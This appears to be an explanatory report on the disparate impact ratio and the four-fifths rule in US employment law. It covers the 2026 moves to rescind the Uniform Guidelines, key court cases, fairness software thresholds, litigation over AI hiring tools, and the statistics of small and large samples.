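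The opinion strangely omits the four-fifths rule. It asserts that virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact on some group, which may be so if any difference in selection rates counts. But under section 4(D), a ratio above four-fifths generally does not count. The agencies wanted a threshold so that they could ignore small differences. An employer that selects 50% of one group and 45% of another has a ratio of 0.9, so it is usually under no pressure from the Guidelines.

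But the rule also lends the opinion some support. Section 4(D) compares each group with whichever group does best, so an employer with applicants from several groups can easily have a ratio below 0.8 for at least one of them. Employers can also easily manage towards a published number. The Guidelines let employers remove adverse impact instead of validating the procedure that causes it, and in their questions and answers the EEOC and the other agencies said that employers could be conscious of race and sex when taking lawful steps to remove it. Some employers would plausibly choose this over an expensive study. Data would be needed to show how many did so by making decisions about individuals according to race, but the opinion relies on court cases and reasoning about incentives.

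### The reply of former agency leaders

EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials and practitioners, published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026. The group includes two former EEOC chairs, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises the group's arguments in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

They begin with the text of Title VII. Since 1964 the statute has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, whatever the employer's motive, but the opinion describes its prohibitions as concerned with motive. They also argue that requiring only plausible job-relatedness contradicts the statute and would encourage employers to use selection criteria without checking them against the job.

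The former officials also criticize the opinion's use of precedent. The opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters case, for the idea that disparate impact is a tool for exposing hidden intent. No other justice joined that concurrence. The *Ricci* majority dealt with the conflict between the two halves of Title VII by letting an employer act on race only when it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The former officials see this as proof that courts can enforce both halves as written. They also regard *Callais* as a poor guide because it concerned the intentional use of race in drawing congressional districts.

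On the constitutional question, the former officials reply that the opinion cites no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into decisions based on race. This criticism is fair, because the opinion's argument depends on how employers behave. But the majority in *Ricci* expressly left open whether its own solution would satisfy the Constitution, and a court could find the incentive troubling without knowing how often employers give in to it. The former officials make the stronger case about what Congress wrote and what *Griggs* decided. It is much harder to predict whether the current Supreme Court would uphold the statute as they read it.

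In their rebuttal, the former officials also discuss automated hiring. They call disparate impact protection "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine whether such systems create unjustified barriers, and they think the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use AI tools that nobody has validated. Burrows adds in her own article that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. This makes a doctrine about intent hard to apply, because an employer that buys a model and doesn't know why it rejects applicants may have no intention to discover. A presumption that the model is job-related would also leave a rejected applicant with little to argue.

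### The rescission

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, was the first agency to abandon the Guidelines after the opinion. Its predecessor, the Civil Service Commission, was one of the four agencies that adopted them in 1978. OPM called the Guidelines unlawful and removed references to them from the federal personnel regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comments afterwards. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are job-related, professionally developed and based on a job analysis. NT Lakis expects the change to have limited practical effects on private employers.

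The EEOC's plans matter more to private employers. In early July 2026 it listed two separate actions on its regulatory agenda. The first would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, which presumably include the four-fifths rule, with a final rule planned for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The second, which was at an earlier stage and had yet to go to public comment, would rescind the requirement to keep records. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the EEOC had not opened the first action to public comment either. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) found that the agenda gave almost no reason for the first action except that the Guidelines are older than the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

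By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December it had apparently not published a final rule, although the month it had planned to do so had passed. Dates on a regulatory agenda are only estimates. Until a final rule takes effect, section 4(D) remains in the EEOC's regulations, even though the agency intends to rely on disparate impact as little as possible.

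The EEOC also can't withdraw the Guidelines for the other agencies that adopted them. According to its agenda entry, the action would not affect how those agencies interpret and apply the text. The Department of Labor has its own copy, eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June 2026. This copy is unlikely to matter much while the same administration runs both agencies, but it could matter to a later one.

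Title VII has never contained a four-fifths rule, so rescission would not change the statute. It requires a complainant to show that a practice "causes a disparate impact" but sets no numerical threshold. A rejected applicant could still sue, and each side's burden of proof would stay the same. State laws and New York City's audit rule are separate and would not change either.

Employers may be among those worse off, because they would no longer have a federal statement that ratios above four-fifths generally don't count as adverse impact. That statement gave them a rough guide to their legal risk, though it never promised immunity. They would also lose a validation method that courts had long accepted as a way to prove business necessity. National Law Review says courts may keep using the same principles, since they rest on decades of research and case law, but it considers the question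 open. It advises employers to keep their validation records.

The record-keeping proposal could affect use of the disparate impact ratio more than the loss of the threshold, because nobody can calculate selection rates by race or sex without knowing the applicants' race and sex. According to Seyfarth, the record-keeping rules and the yearly workforce reports that larger employers file with the EEOC have been employers' legal basis for collecting this information. The EEOC also wants to end the reports. When the commission voted 2–1 on them, Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as necessary for disparate impact analyses, validation studies and employers' checks on themselves. Lucas replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion and said that a future proposal would deal with those issues, Seyfarth reports. An employer that stopped asking applicants for their race and sex could still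 be sued over a hiring model, but neither side would have the four counts needed to calculate the ratio.

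## Does a ratio below 80% prove unlawful discrimination?

A ratio below 80% does not prove unlawful discrimination. It can help a complainant show that a practice has an unequal effect, which is the first of three steps in a disparate impact case, but sometimes it isn't enough even for that. In 1985 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, refused to let plaintiffs rely on the four-fifths rule because their sample was too small. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case with thousands of results, the same court refused to let an employer rely on the rule, so a ratio above 80% may not be enough to defeat a claim there.

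### Three court decisions

In 1978 the state of Connecticut required welfare employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written exam. The state's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that 26 of the 48 Black candidates (54%) and 206 of the 259 white candidates (79.5%) had passed, a ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had failed sued the state. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%), all of whom had passed the exam. It then argued that the overall result was a complete defence, because Black candidates had been promoted at a higher rate than white ones.

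In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's chance to compete, and that a person shut out by an unjustified exam gains nothing when the employer promotes others of the same race. Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove their case, the employer should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process.

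Powell had a point about the logic of the proof, but his approach would have let an employer keep a useless exam as long as it corrected the imbalance later. *Teal* also shows that the ratio depends on which stage is measured. At the exam, the Black candidates' rate was 68% of the white candidates' rate. At the end of the process, the white candidates' rate was 59% of the Black candidates' rate. By the four-fifths rule, the exam had an adverse impact on Black candidates and the whole process had one on white candidates. Connecticut did not dispute that its exam failed the rule, but that established only the first step of the plaintiffs' case. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills the job needed.

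The "bottom line" approach in the Uniform Guidelines did not help the state, because it is only an enforcement policy. It follows fairly directly that an employer whose automated résumé filter rejects women at a much higher rate than men cannot defend the filter by pointing to interviewers who later favoured women.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that disparate impact can apply to subjective decisions, not only to tests like the exam in *Teal*, which had a pass mark. Clara Watson, who was Black, worked for a Texas bank with about 80 employees and applied for four promotions in 1980 and 1981. The bank had no formal criteria for these decisions. Each time, white supervisors used their own judgment and chose a white candidate. The Court reasoned that if subjective decisions were exempt, Duke Power could have protected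 its diploma requirement and its tests from challenge by adding a short interview.

Later courts quote a footnote about the four-fifths rule, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion, so it is not binding. The four noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". They also declined to adopt a fixed level of statistical significance. In their view, a disparity had to be substantial enough to suggest that the practice caused it, and judges should decide that case by case. Three other justices disagreed with them about the employer's burden of proof but wrote that they did not object to this account of what the plaintiff must show.

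The Supreme Court sent Watson's case back without deciding whether the bank's figures showed a disparate impact, and warned that there might be too little data for any meaningful analysis.

In *Jones*, by contrast, the plaintiffs had plenty of data, but the gap in pass rates was tiny. From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of those on white ones. The ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers the department had fired, denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives in hair types common among Black people. The department's experts disputed this.

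The trial judge ruled for the department in 2012. Califano and Kappelman (2012), two employment lawyers, quote the judge as saying the question was "not even close", because the pass rate for Black officers was at least 97% of the rate for white officers. But Black officers tested positive more than four times as often as white officers. The First Circuit called both comparisons unhelpful and asked instead whether chance could explain the gap. Over the eight years, the gap was more than seven standard deviations from what equal chances would produce, which all but rules out chance.

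The department replied that a disparity should also have to be large enough to matter in practice, and it offered the four-fifths rule as the measure. The judges took this argument seriously because the Uniform Guidelines refer to practical significance, a very small disparity is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and it is hard to be confident that an alternative would reduce a disparity that is already small. But they knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, and they thought the four-fifths rule was a poor one. They imagined a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers whose new policy leads it to fire 90 Black officers and no white ones. The policy passes the four-fifths rule because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, compared with 100% of the white officers. If the same department gave a raise to 12 white officers and 3 Black officers, the rates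 would be 1% and 0.6%, and the raise would fail the rule.

Calculating the ratio from firings instead would not fix the rule. The policy under which 90 Black officers lose their jobs would rightly fail, but so would any policy under which the department fired one Black officer and nobody else.

The judges therefore held that statistical significance was enough for the first step. They expected the remaining steps to deal with trivial disparities, since an employer with a good reason for its practice can still win, and a smaller disparity makes it harder to prove that an alternative would reduce it. They also asked why anyone should keep a practice that serves no sufficient business need merely because it harms few people. That is a good argument against useless practices, but a very large employer may still have to justify a sound practice in court over a gap too small to notice without statistical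 analysis.

Not all other appeals courts have gone as far. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, found no disparate impact in a 1991 case where the gap was statistically significant but limited in size. Two standard significance tests can also give different results for the same figures. The courts do share a reluctance to let the four-fifths rule decide a case. According to Watkins and colleagues, a federal court held in *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021), a case against a trucking company, that satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence.

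The Boston plaintiffs won the first step, but that did not decide the case. On a second appeal in 2016, eleven years after they had sued, the First Circuit accepted that the hair test was job related. It left open whether the department had refused a less discriminatory alternative, such as following up positive hair tests with urine tests.

### How the rule became a metric

Watkins and colleagues objected to the disparate impact metric in a 2022 preprint, and Watkins and Chen published a longer version in 2024. They argue that computer scientists use "disparate impact" for three things: a body of law; a finding that a court or regulator makes after working through the evidence, the justification and the alternatives; and a machine learning metric that takes a minute to calculate in a spreadsheet. Someone who reports that a model "has disparate impact" may mean only that a ratio is 0.78,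 but a lawyer will hear an accusation, or the start of one, that the model is unlawful.

To show how the metric came loose from the regulation, they rewrite the four-fifths rule one change at a time until it becomes the definition that Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2014:

| Step | Change | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agencies "generally" regard a low ratio as evidence → a low ratio *is* disparate impact | The agencies' discretion and the rest of the legal analysis |
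| 2 | Selection for a job → any favourable outcome | The link to employment |
| 3 | Race, sex and ethnic groups → any trait with two values | Separate comparisons for each group |
| 4 | The group with the highest rate → the majority group | The benchmark, if the majority is not the group that does best |
| 5 | A general definition → the data set in hand | The choice of comparison population |

Watkins and colleagues consider the first, third and fourth steps faulty. They accept the second as a legitimate generalisation if it is clear which outcome is good for the person concerned. They consider the fifth logically valid, but point out that whom the comparison covers now depends on the rows of the data set.

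Better programming can undo the third and fourth steps, as New York's formula does, but it cannot undo the first, which leaves out the arguments about why the employer uses the practice and what else it could use. The second step seems more serious than their notation implies. Federal agencies adopted the rule for employment decisions, and carrying it into lending or medicine suggests that regulators there use it too. Watkins and colleagues note that Regulations B and C, the federal rules on equal access to credit and on the reporting of mortgage data, do not mention it.

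They acknowledge that Feldman and colleagues had described their use of four-fifths as a notational convenience, and that it is hard to show how much that one paper influenced what software developers did next. But their conclusion that the metric is largely irrelevant to a legal finding goes a little too far, because the ratio can be relevant evidence even though it is not itself a finding. The justices noted in *Watson* that lower courts have sometimes turned to the Guidelines for help, and in *Teal* everyone accepted, based on the four-fifths rule, that the exam had a disparate impact.

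### The threshold in fairness software

Watkins and colleagues looked at seven software products for checking models, with figures from 16 February 2022. Six of them suggested an 80% threshold:

| Product | Downloads | Name for the ratio | Suggested 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes |
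| Audit-AI | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | Not available | Disparate impact | Yes |
| FairPlay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Some of the products went well beyond the regulation. The hiring-software company pymetrics, in its documentation for Audit-AI, called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the law has never required such a ratio. Aequitas applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, and told users that an audit within the range would pass. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the same range in a tutorial about medical spending. FairPlay sorted mortgage lending into bands below 80%, from 80% to 90% and above 90%, although federal lending rules contain no such bands. H2O.ai warned in a paper that the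 threshold might not be relevant to other measures, but introduced the rule in a blog post while discussing hiring, housing and public policy in general.

The preprint and the later article both use the popularity of these products to argue that the confusion could do widespread harm. The download figures support this less well than they seem to. Fairlearn, the one product that avoided both the threshold and the legal name, accounts for 58% of the downloads in the table. Downloads are also a poor guide to use, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But leaving out the threshold did not always keep users from applying it. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, when there was none, took 80% from AI Fairness 360.

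By June 2026, Fairlearn had added a section to its documentation that calls the four-fifths rule "often misapplied". The section cites Watkins and colleagues, warns that the rule may give users an unjustified sense of safety from legal action, and states that the rule has no validity outside United States employment law. The same page still lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity. The other entries in the table describe the products as they were in 2022, and their makers may have changed the wording since.

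A simple threshold can still be useful outside a regulator's office. The First Circuit refused to let the four-fifths rule decide the case, but called it a potentially helpful rule of thumb for employers who don't want to carry out a fuller statistical analysis. A developer who finds that a lending model approves one group at 0.6 times the rate of another has found a gap worth investigating, whatever the ratio means under lending law. A fixed threshold also makes it harder for a team to decide, after seeing the result, that the gap is acceptable.

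Watkins and colleagues worry that companies will treat a passing ratio as a certificate and skip the harder work of finding out why selection rates differ between groups. They acknowledge having no data on how often this happens, but the risk is plausible because the test is easy to run and easy to manipulate. Most of the risk comes from the messages the software displays. "Ratio 0.76: check the cause" is a sensible message, but "Fair" or "legally compliant" is not, whatever the ratio.

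### Claims against automated systems

The best-known American case about automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, has not reached the stage at which a court would consider a ratio. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its products rejected many of his applications. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

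In late 2026 the parties are disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants for their claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to reject the classes and break up the group bringing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments from the court filings. The arguments show how hard it can be even to calculate a ratio.

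One of them concerns the practice itself. The plaintiffs challenge three features, one that compares a résumé with a job posting, one that measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the decisions. If that is right, there may be no single selection rate for "Workday's AI". A low match score is not a rejection unless a recruiter or a setting makes it one. In *Watson*, the justices cited an earlier case in which a lower average score for Black candidates did not prove that a test had excluded them, because the test had no cut-off and was only one of many factors. But under *Watson*, an employer can't escape scrutiny just because a person makes the final choice.

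Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that the expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged does not include applicants' ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate a ratio for age groups. Even with them, the four-fifths rule would not formally apply, because the Uniform Guidelines exclude claims under the age discrimination statute.

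Finally, Workday points out that applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection are not a representative sample. Testing whether the features matter would require comparing how often older and younger applicants got through at each kind of employer. Workday's arguments present only one side, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

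State law may matter more as federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact enforcement. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, to these systems, and they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did in response, so a ratio of 0.81 in an old report would do little to help an employer's defence. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, so a rejected applicant in California could still have the data to calculate a ratio even if the EEOC drops its own record-keeping rule.

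Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whether or not they intend it. In Connecticut, a law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Under such a law, an employer cannot excuse a decision by saying that software made it, but an applicant still has to show that the decision was discriminatory.

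In lending and housing, the four-fifths rule never had the official role that it has in employment, and a lender's ratio of 0.8 would not settle whether it had discriminated unlawfully. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does, so credit claims have depended more on regulators. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, and in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its own disparate impact regulation. The housing proposal could not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, but the credit proposal would remove much of the legal basis for a rejected borrower's disparate impact claim.

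### The Montgomery County schools case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could affect what counts as evidence of an impact. Montgomery County, Maryland, chooses students for its selective middle schools by a lottery among those who meet certain criteria, none of which mentions race. The Association for Education Fairness claims that the county adopted the criteria to reduce the number of Asian American students, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

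Unlike a disparate impact claim under *Griggs*, a constitutional claim requires a discriminatory purpose, and the association says it has evidence of one. The question before the Court is whether the association must also show that Asian American students made up a smaller share of the students admitted than of the applicants. They made up a larger share, as PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research organisation that supports the county's policy, points out. The lower courts ruled for the county.

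The disparate impact ratio compares groups under one procedure, so it cannot measure a loss that comes from replacing one procedure with another. Suppose 1,000 students apply for 100 places, and 400 of them are Asian American. The schools admit 60 Asian American students under the old criteria and 44 under the new ones. Under the new criteria, the selection rate is 11% for Asian American students and 9.3% for everyone else, a ratio of 1.18. By that comparison, the new criteria do not harm Asian American students. But their own selection rate has fallen from 15% to 11%, and dividing the new rate by the old one gives 0.73.

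The law professor Somin (2026) argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that the lower courts' test would let a government target any group that is doing well, as long as it does not push the group below its share of the applicants. Somin is not neutral, since he has long criticised the test and is married to a lawyer who represented the plaintiffs in a similar case from Virginia. His objection is still strong where there is good evidence of purpose. But comparing the new results with the old ones also has a weakness, because it takes the old results as the proper baseline even if the old criteria were unfair. PRRAC notes that the county could still win under a different test, but it worries more that the justices will go beyond the question and restrict race-neutral efforts to promote diversity.

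A ruling would not directly change Title VII, and the equal protection guarantee does not bind private employers. But a public employer or university that retrains a model to raise its ratio to 0.8 is also changing a neutral procedure with group results in mind. If the number of places is fixed, some other group's selection rate has to fall. If the association wins, members of that group may be able to challenge the change even though the new model still selects them at the highest rate of any group.

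## How reliable is the ratio in small and very large samples?

An employer who hires 2 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men has a disparate impact ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. But with five jobs and ten applicants in each group, no split could be more equal, so every way of filling the jobs fails the rule. A lender that approves 4,800 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men easily passes with a ratio of 0.96, although a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times if the true approval rates were equal.

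The ratio can serve as an estimate of what the same procedure would produce in the long run, with far more applicants. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that an employer who uses a test only once has nothing to estimate, because the difference in selection rates is what actually happened. But most employers plan to keep using a test or a model, so they need to know how far this year's ratio may be from the long-run one.

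### Building a confidence interval

Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself is lopsided: it can't go below 0 but has no upper limit. On the log scale, ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from equality. If the two groups have selection rates $r_1$ and $r_0$ and numbers of applicants $n_1$ and $n_0$, the standard error of the logarithm, which is the typical size of its chance error, is approximately

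$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1-r_1}{n_1 r_1} + \frac{1-r_0}{n_0 r_0}}$$

Since $n_1 r_1$ is the number of people selected from the first group, a large pool of applicants doesn't help much if only a handful succeed. For the employer with five jobs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The logarithm of 0.667 is −0.405.
2. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8/2 + 0.7/3} = 0.796$.
3. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.560, in each direction. It runs from −1.965 to 1.155.
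4. Converting back from logarithms gives $e^{-1.965} = 0.14$ and $e^{1.155} = 3.17$.

About 95% of intervals built this way contain the long-run ratio. This one is too wide to be useful, because the women's long-run rate could be anywhere from a seventh to three times the men's. With counts this small, the formula is also only a rough guide. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants, so the employer would need about 15 years of the same results before the interval excluded 1.

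For the lender, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.52/4{,}800 + 0.5/5{,}000} = 0.0144$. The logarithm of 0.96 is −0.0408, which is 2.8 standard errors below zero, the value for equal approval rates. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.93 to 0.99. The approval rates very probably differ, but the ratio is well above 0.8.

Data can show that the true ratio is below 1 without showing that it is below 0.8. The Connecticut exam in *Teal* had a ratio of 0.68, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.89. The whole interval is below 1, which is good evidence that the exam had unequal pass rates, but it includes 0.8, so it doesn't establish that the true ratio was below that threshold.

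In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) proposed intervals for machine-learning audits because researchers often reported fairness measures without accounting for sampling error. They used the delta method, a standard way to approximate the error of a number calculated from several averages. Their interval is the ratio plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error, which equals the ratio multiplied by the $SE$ above. In large samples this gives nearly the same interval as the logarithm method. For the five jobs, it would run from −0.37 to 1.71, even though the ratio cannot be negative.

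An auditor can also resample the data, as *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) mentions. A common method is to draw thousands of new data sets of the same size from the original, with replacement, calculate the ratio in each, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the ratios.

In one example, Besse and colleagues compare loan outcomes by applicants' origin in German Credit, a data set often used in fairness research. The ratio is 0.77, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data cannot show discrimination by the bank, because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8. But under the formal test they define earlier, the ratio is presumed to be 0.8 or lower unless the data show otherwise, and a ratio of 0.77 can't overturn that presumption either. The result therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof, and the interval is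 more informative than either verdict. The interval also lies entirely below 1, so the groups probably did have different success rates.

Intervals are also useful for comparing models. Besse and colleagues trained a model on a data set of 29,825 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When sex was one of the inputs, the ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.25, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.30. Without it, the ratio was 0.27, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.31. The intervals largely overlap, so the small rise is not reliable evidence that removing sex helped.

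### False alarms and missed disparities

Suppose 50 people from each of two groups apply, and the true selection rate is 50% for both. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is $\sqrt{0.5/25 + 0.5/25} = 0.2$. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, about 1.1 standard errors below the value for equal rates. By the normal approximation, chance alone puts the first group's rate below four-fifths of the second's about 13% of the time, and the reverse is equally likely. About a quarter of employers in this position would therefore fail the rule even though their procedure is even-handed.

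The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on the selection rate:

| Applicants in each group | False alarms if the true rates are 50% | False alarms if the true rates are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | Too few selected for the approximation |
| 200 | 3% | 46% |
| 500 | Under 0.1% | 24% |
| 2,000 | Under 0.1% | 2% |

The ratio can be unreliable even with 1,000 applicants if the employer selects few of them. An employer that selects 10% of 1,000 applicants has about the same risk of a false alarm as one that selects half of 100.

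The rule also misses real disparities. If the true rates are 35% and 50%, the true ratio is 0.7, but with 50 people in each group, the observed ratio will be 0.8 or higher about 29% of the time.

Soon after federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, calculated how often it would miss actual discrimination and how often it would flag procedures that treated everyone alike. The calculations covered a range of true pass rates, with samples from two groups and from three. Both errors were common in many situations.

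Greenberg also calculated how many applicants each group needs for the expected lowest pass rate to be at least four-fifths of the expected highest, when up to ten groups have the same true pass rate. The number rises quickly with the number of groups, because it becomes more likely that one group does unusually well by luck and becomes the benchmark. If the true rate is 50%, the normal approximation gives about 26 applicants per group for two groups, 86 for four and 192 for ten.

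Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated employers in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*. In their first study, the employers selected in two stages from pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. The groups had identical score distributions, so every failure of the four-fifths rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority group, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, false alarms occurred 10% to 35% of the time. This is to be expected, because at a selection rate of 10% only two or three of the 24 minority applicants succeed. Checking each failure with a significance test removed many of the false alarms.

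In their second study, Roth and colleagues gave the groups different average scores, based on published research about real selection procedures. Simulated employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview failed the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Significance tests removed some of these failures but fewer than in the first study, as expected, because the differences were real. The simulation can't show whether those differences were related to the job.

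### Two or three standard deviations

The Supreme Court had set out a way to allow for chance a year before the Uniform Guidelines. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a man convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that officials had kept Mexican Americans off the grand juries there. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688. The U.S. Supreme Court measured the shortfall in standard deviations, using the formula for repeated random draws:

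$$\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12$$

The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations, and the Court put the probability of a departure that large occurring by chance at less than 1 in $10^{140}$. It added that with such large samples, a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations".

Lawyers have quoted those words ever since, but two and three standard deviations are very different thresholds. Chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, about one time in 22, and a gap of more than three about one time in 370.

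Three months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court applied the method to hiring. The district, in suburban St. Louis, had hired 405 new teachers over two years, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. In the county and city together, 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district argued that the comparison should leave out the city, which had been trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. In the rest of the county the figure was 5.7%, which implies about 23 Black teachers, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. Because the result of the test depended on the benchmark, the Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right.

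The Court also said in *Hazelwood* that statistical proof did not require precise calculations of significance. Both cases concerned intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact. Ruling out chance is a natural step towards inferring a motive, but a disparate impact case does not require that inference, so it is less obvious that a tiny gap should matter because it is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

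### Fisher's exact test

*Castaneda* and *Hazelwood* compared one group's share of the people chosen with a fixed share of some population. To compare two groups of applicants, the usual test divides the difference between their selection rates by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{r_0 - r_1}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}}$$

Here $r$ is the selection rate for everyone together. Statisticians conventionally call the difference significant at the 5% level if $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the exam in *Teal*, $Z$ is about 3.8. The test relies on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when the counts are very small.

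Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting possibilities. It takes as given the size of each group and the total number of people selected, and it gives the probability that a random draw would divide the places at least as unevenly as the employer did. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20. If ten are men and ten are women:

| Split of the five jobs | Ratio | Share of random draws at least as uneven |
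|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 and 1 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 3.3% |

By this test, an employer who hires four men and one woman does not have a statistically significant disparity at the 5% level. With five hires, the disparity would be significant only if all five were men. This result reasonably reflects how weak the evidence is, but it does not show that the women who applied were treated fairly.

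Experts disagree about whether to use Fisher's test. Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984), in *What Happened in Hazelwood*, regard it as the appropriate procedure. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests and advise against it because it gives too few false alarms. A test that gives fewer false alarms also misses more real disparities. In the example, the test should give false alarms 5% of the time but gives them only 3.3% of the time, because no possible split comes closer to 5%. Collins and Morris found that the ordinary $Z$ test did reasonably well unless the sample was extremely small.

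The right significance test depends partly on how the employer selects people. Fisher's test suits an employer with a fixed number of jobs. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Boardman, 1979) gives exact error probabilities for the four-fifths rule in this situation. Fisher's test suits an exam less well if everyone above the pass mark passes, because the number of passes isn't fixed in advance.

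Collins and Morris also found that every test they tried had low power in small samples, which matters more than the choice of test. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. In the earlier example, with true rates of 35% and 50% and 50 people in each group, a $Z$ test misses the difference about two times in three. The four-fifths rule misses it only 29% of the time, but it also produces many false alarms. Cascio and Aguinis warn employers not to read a nonsignificant result as evidence that the selection rates are equal.

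### Too much data

The legal scholar Elaine Shoben argued in 1978 that a significance test should replace the four-fifths rule, because the rule ignores the size of the sample. But as the sample grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, and a significance test can detect smaller and smaller differences. Two groups hardly ever have exactly the same long-run selection rate, so with enough applicants almost any procedure will fail the test.

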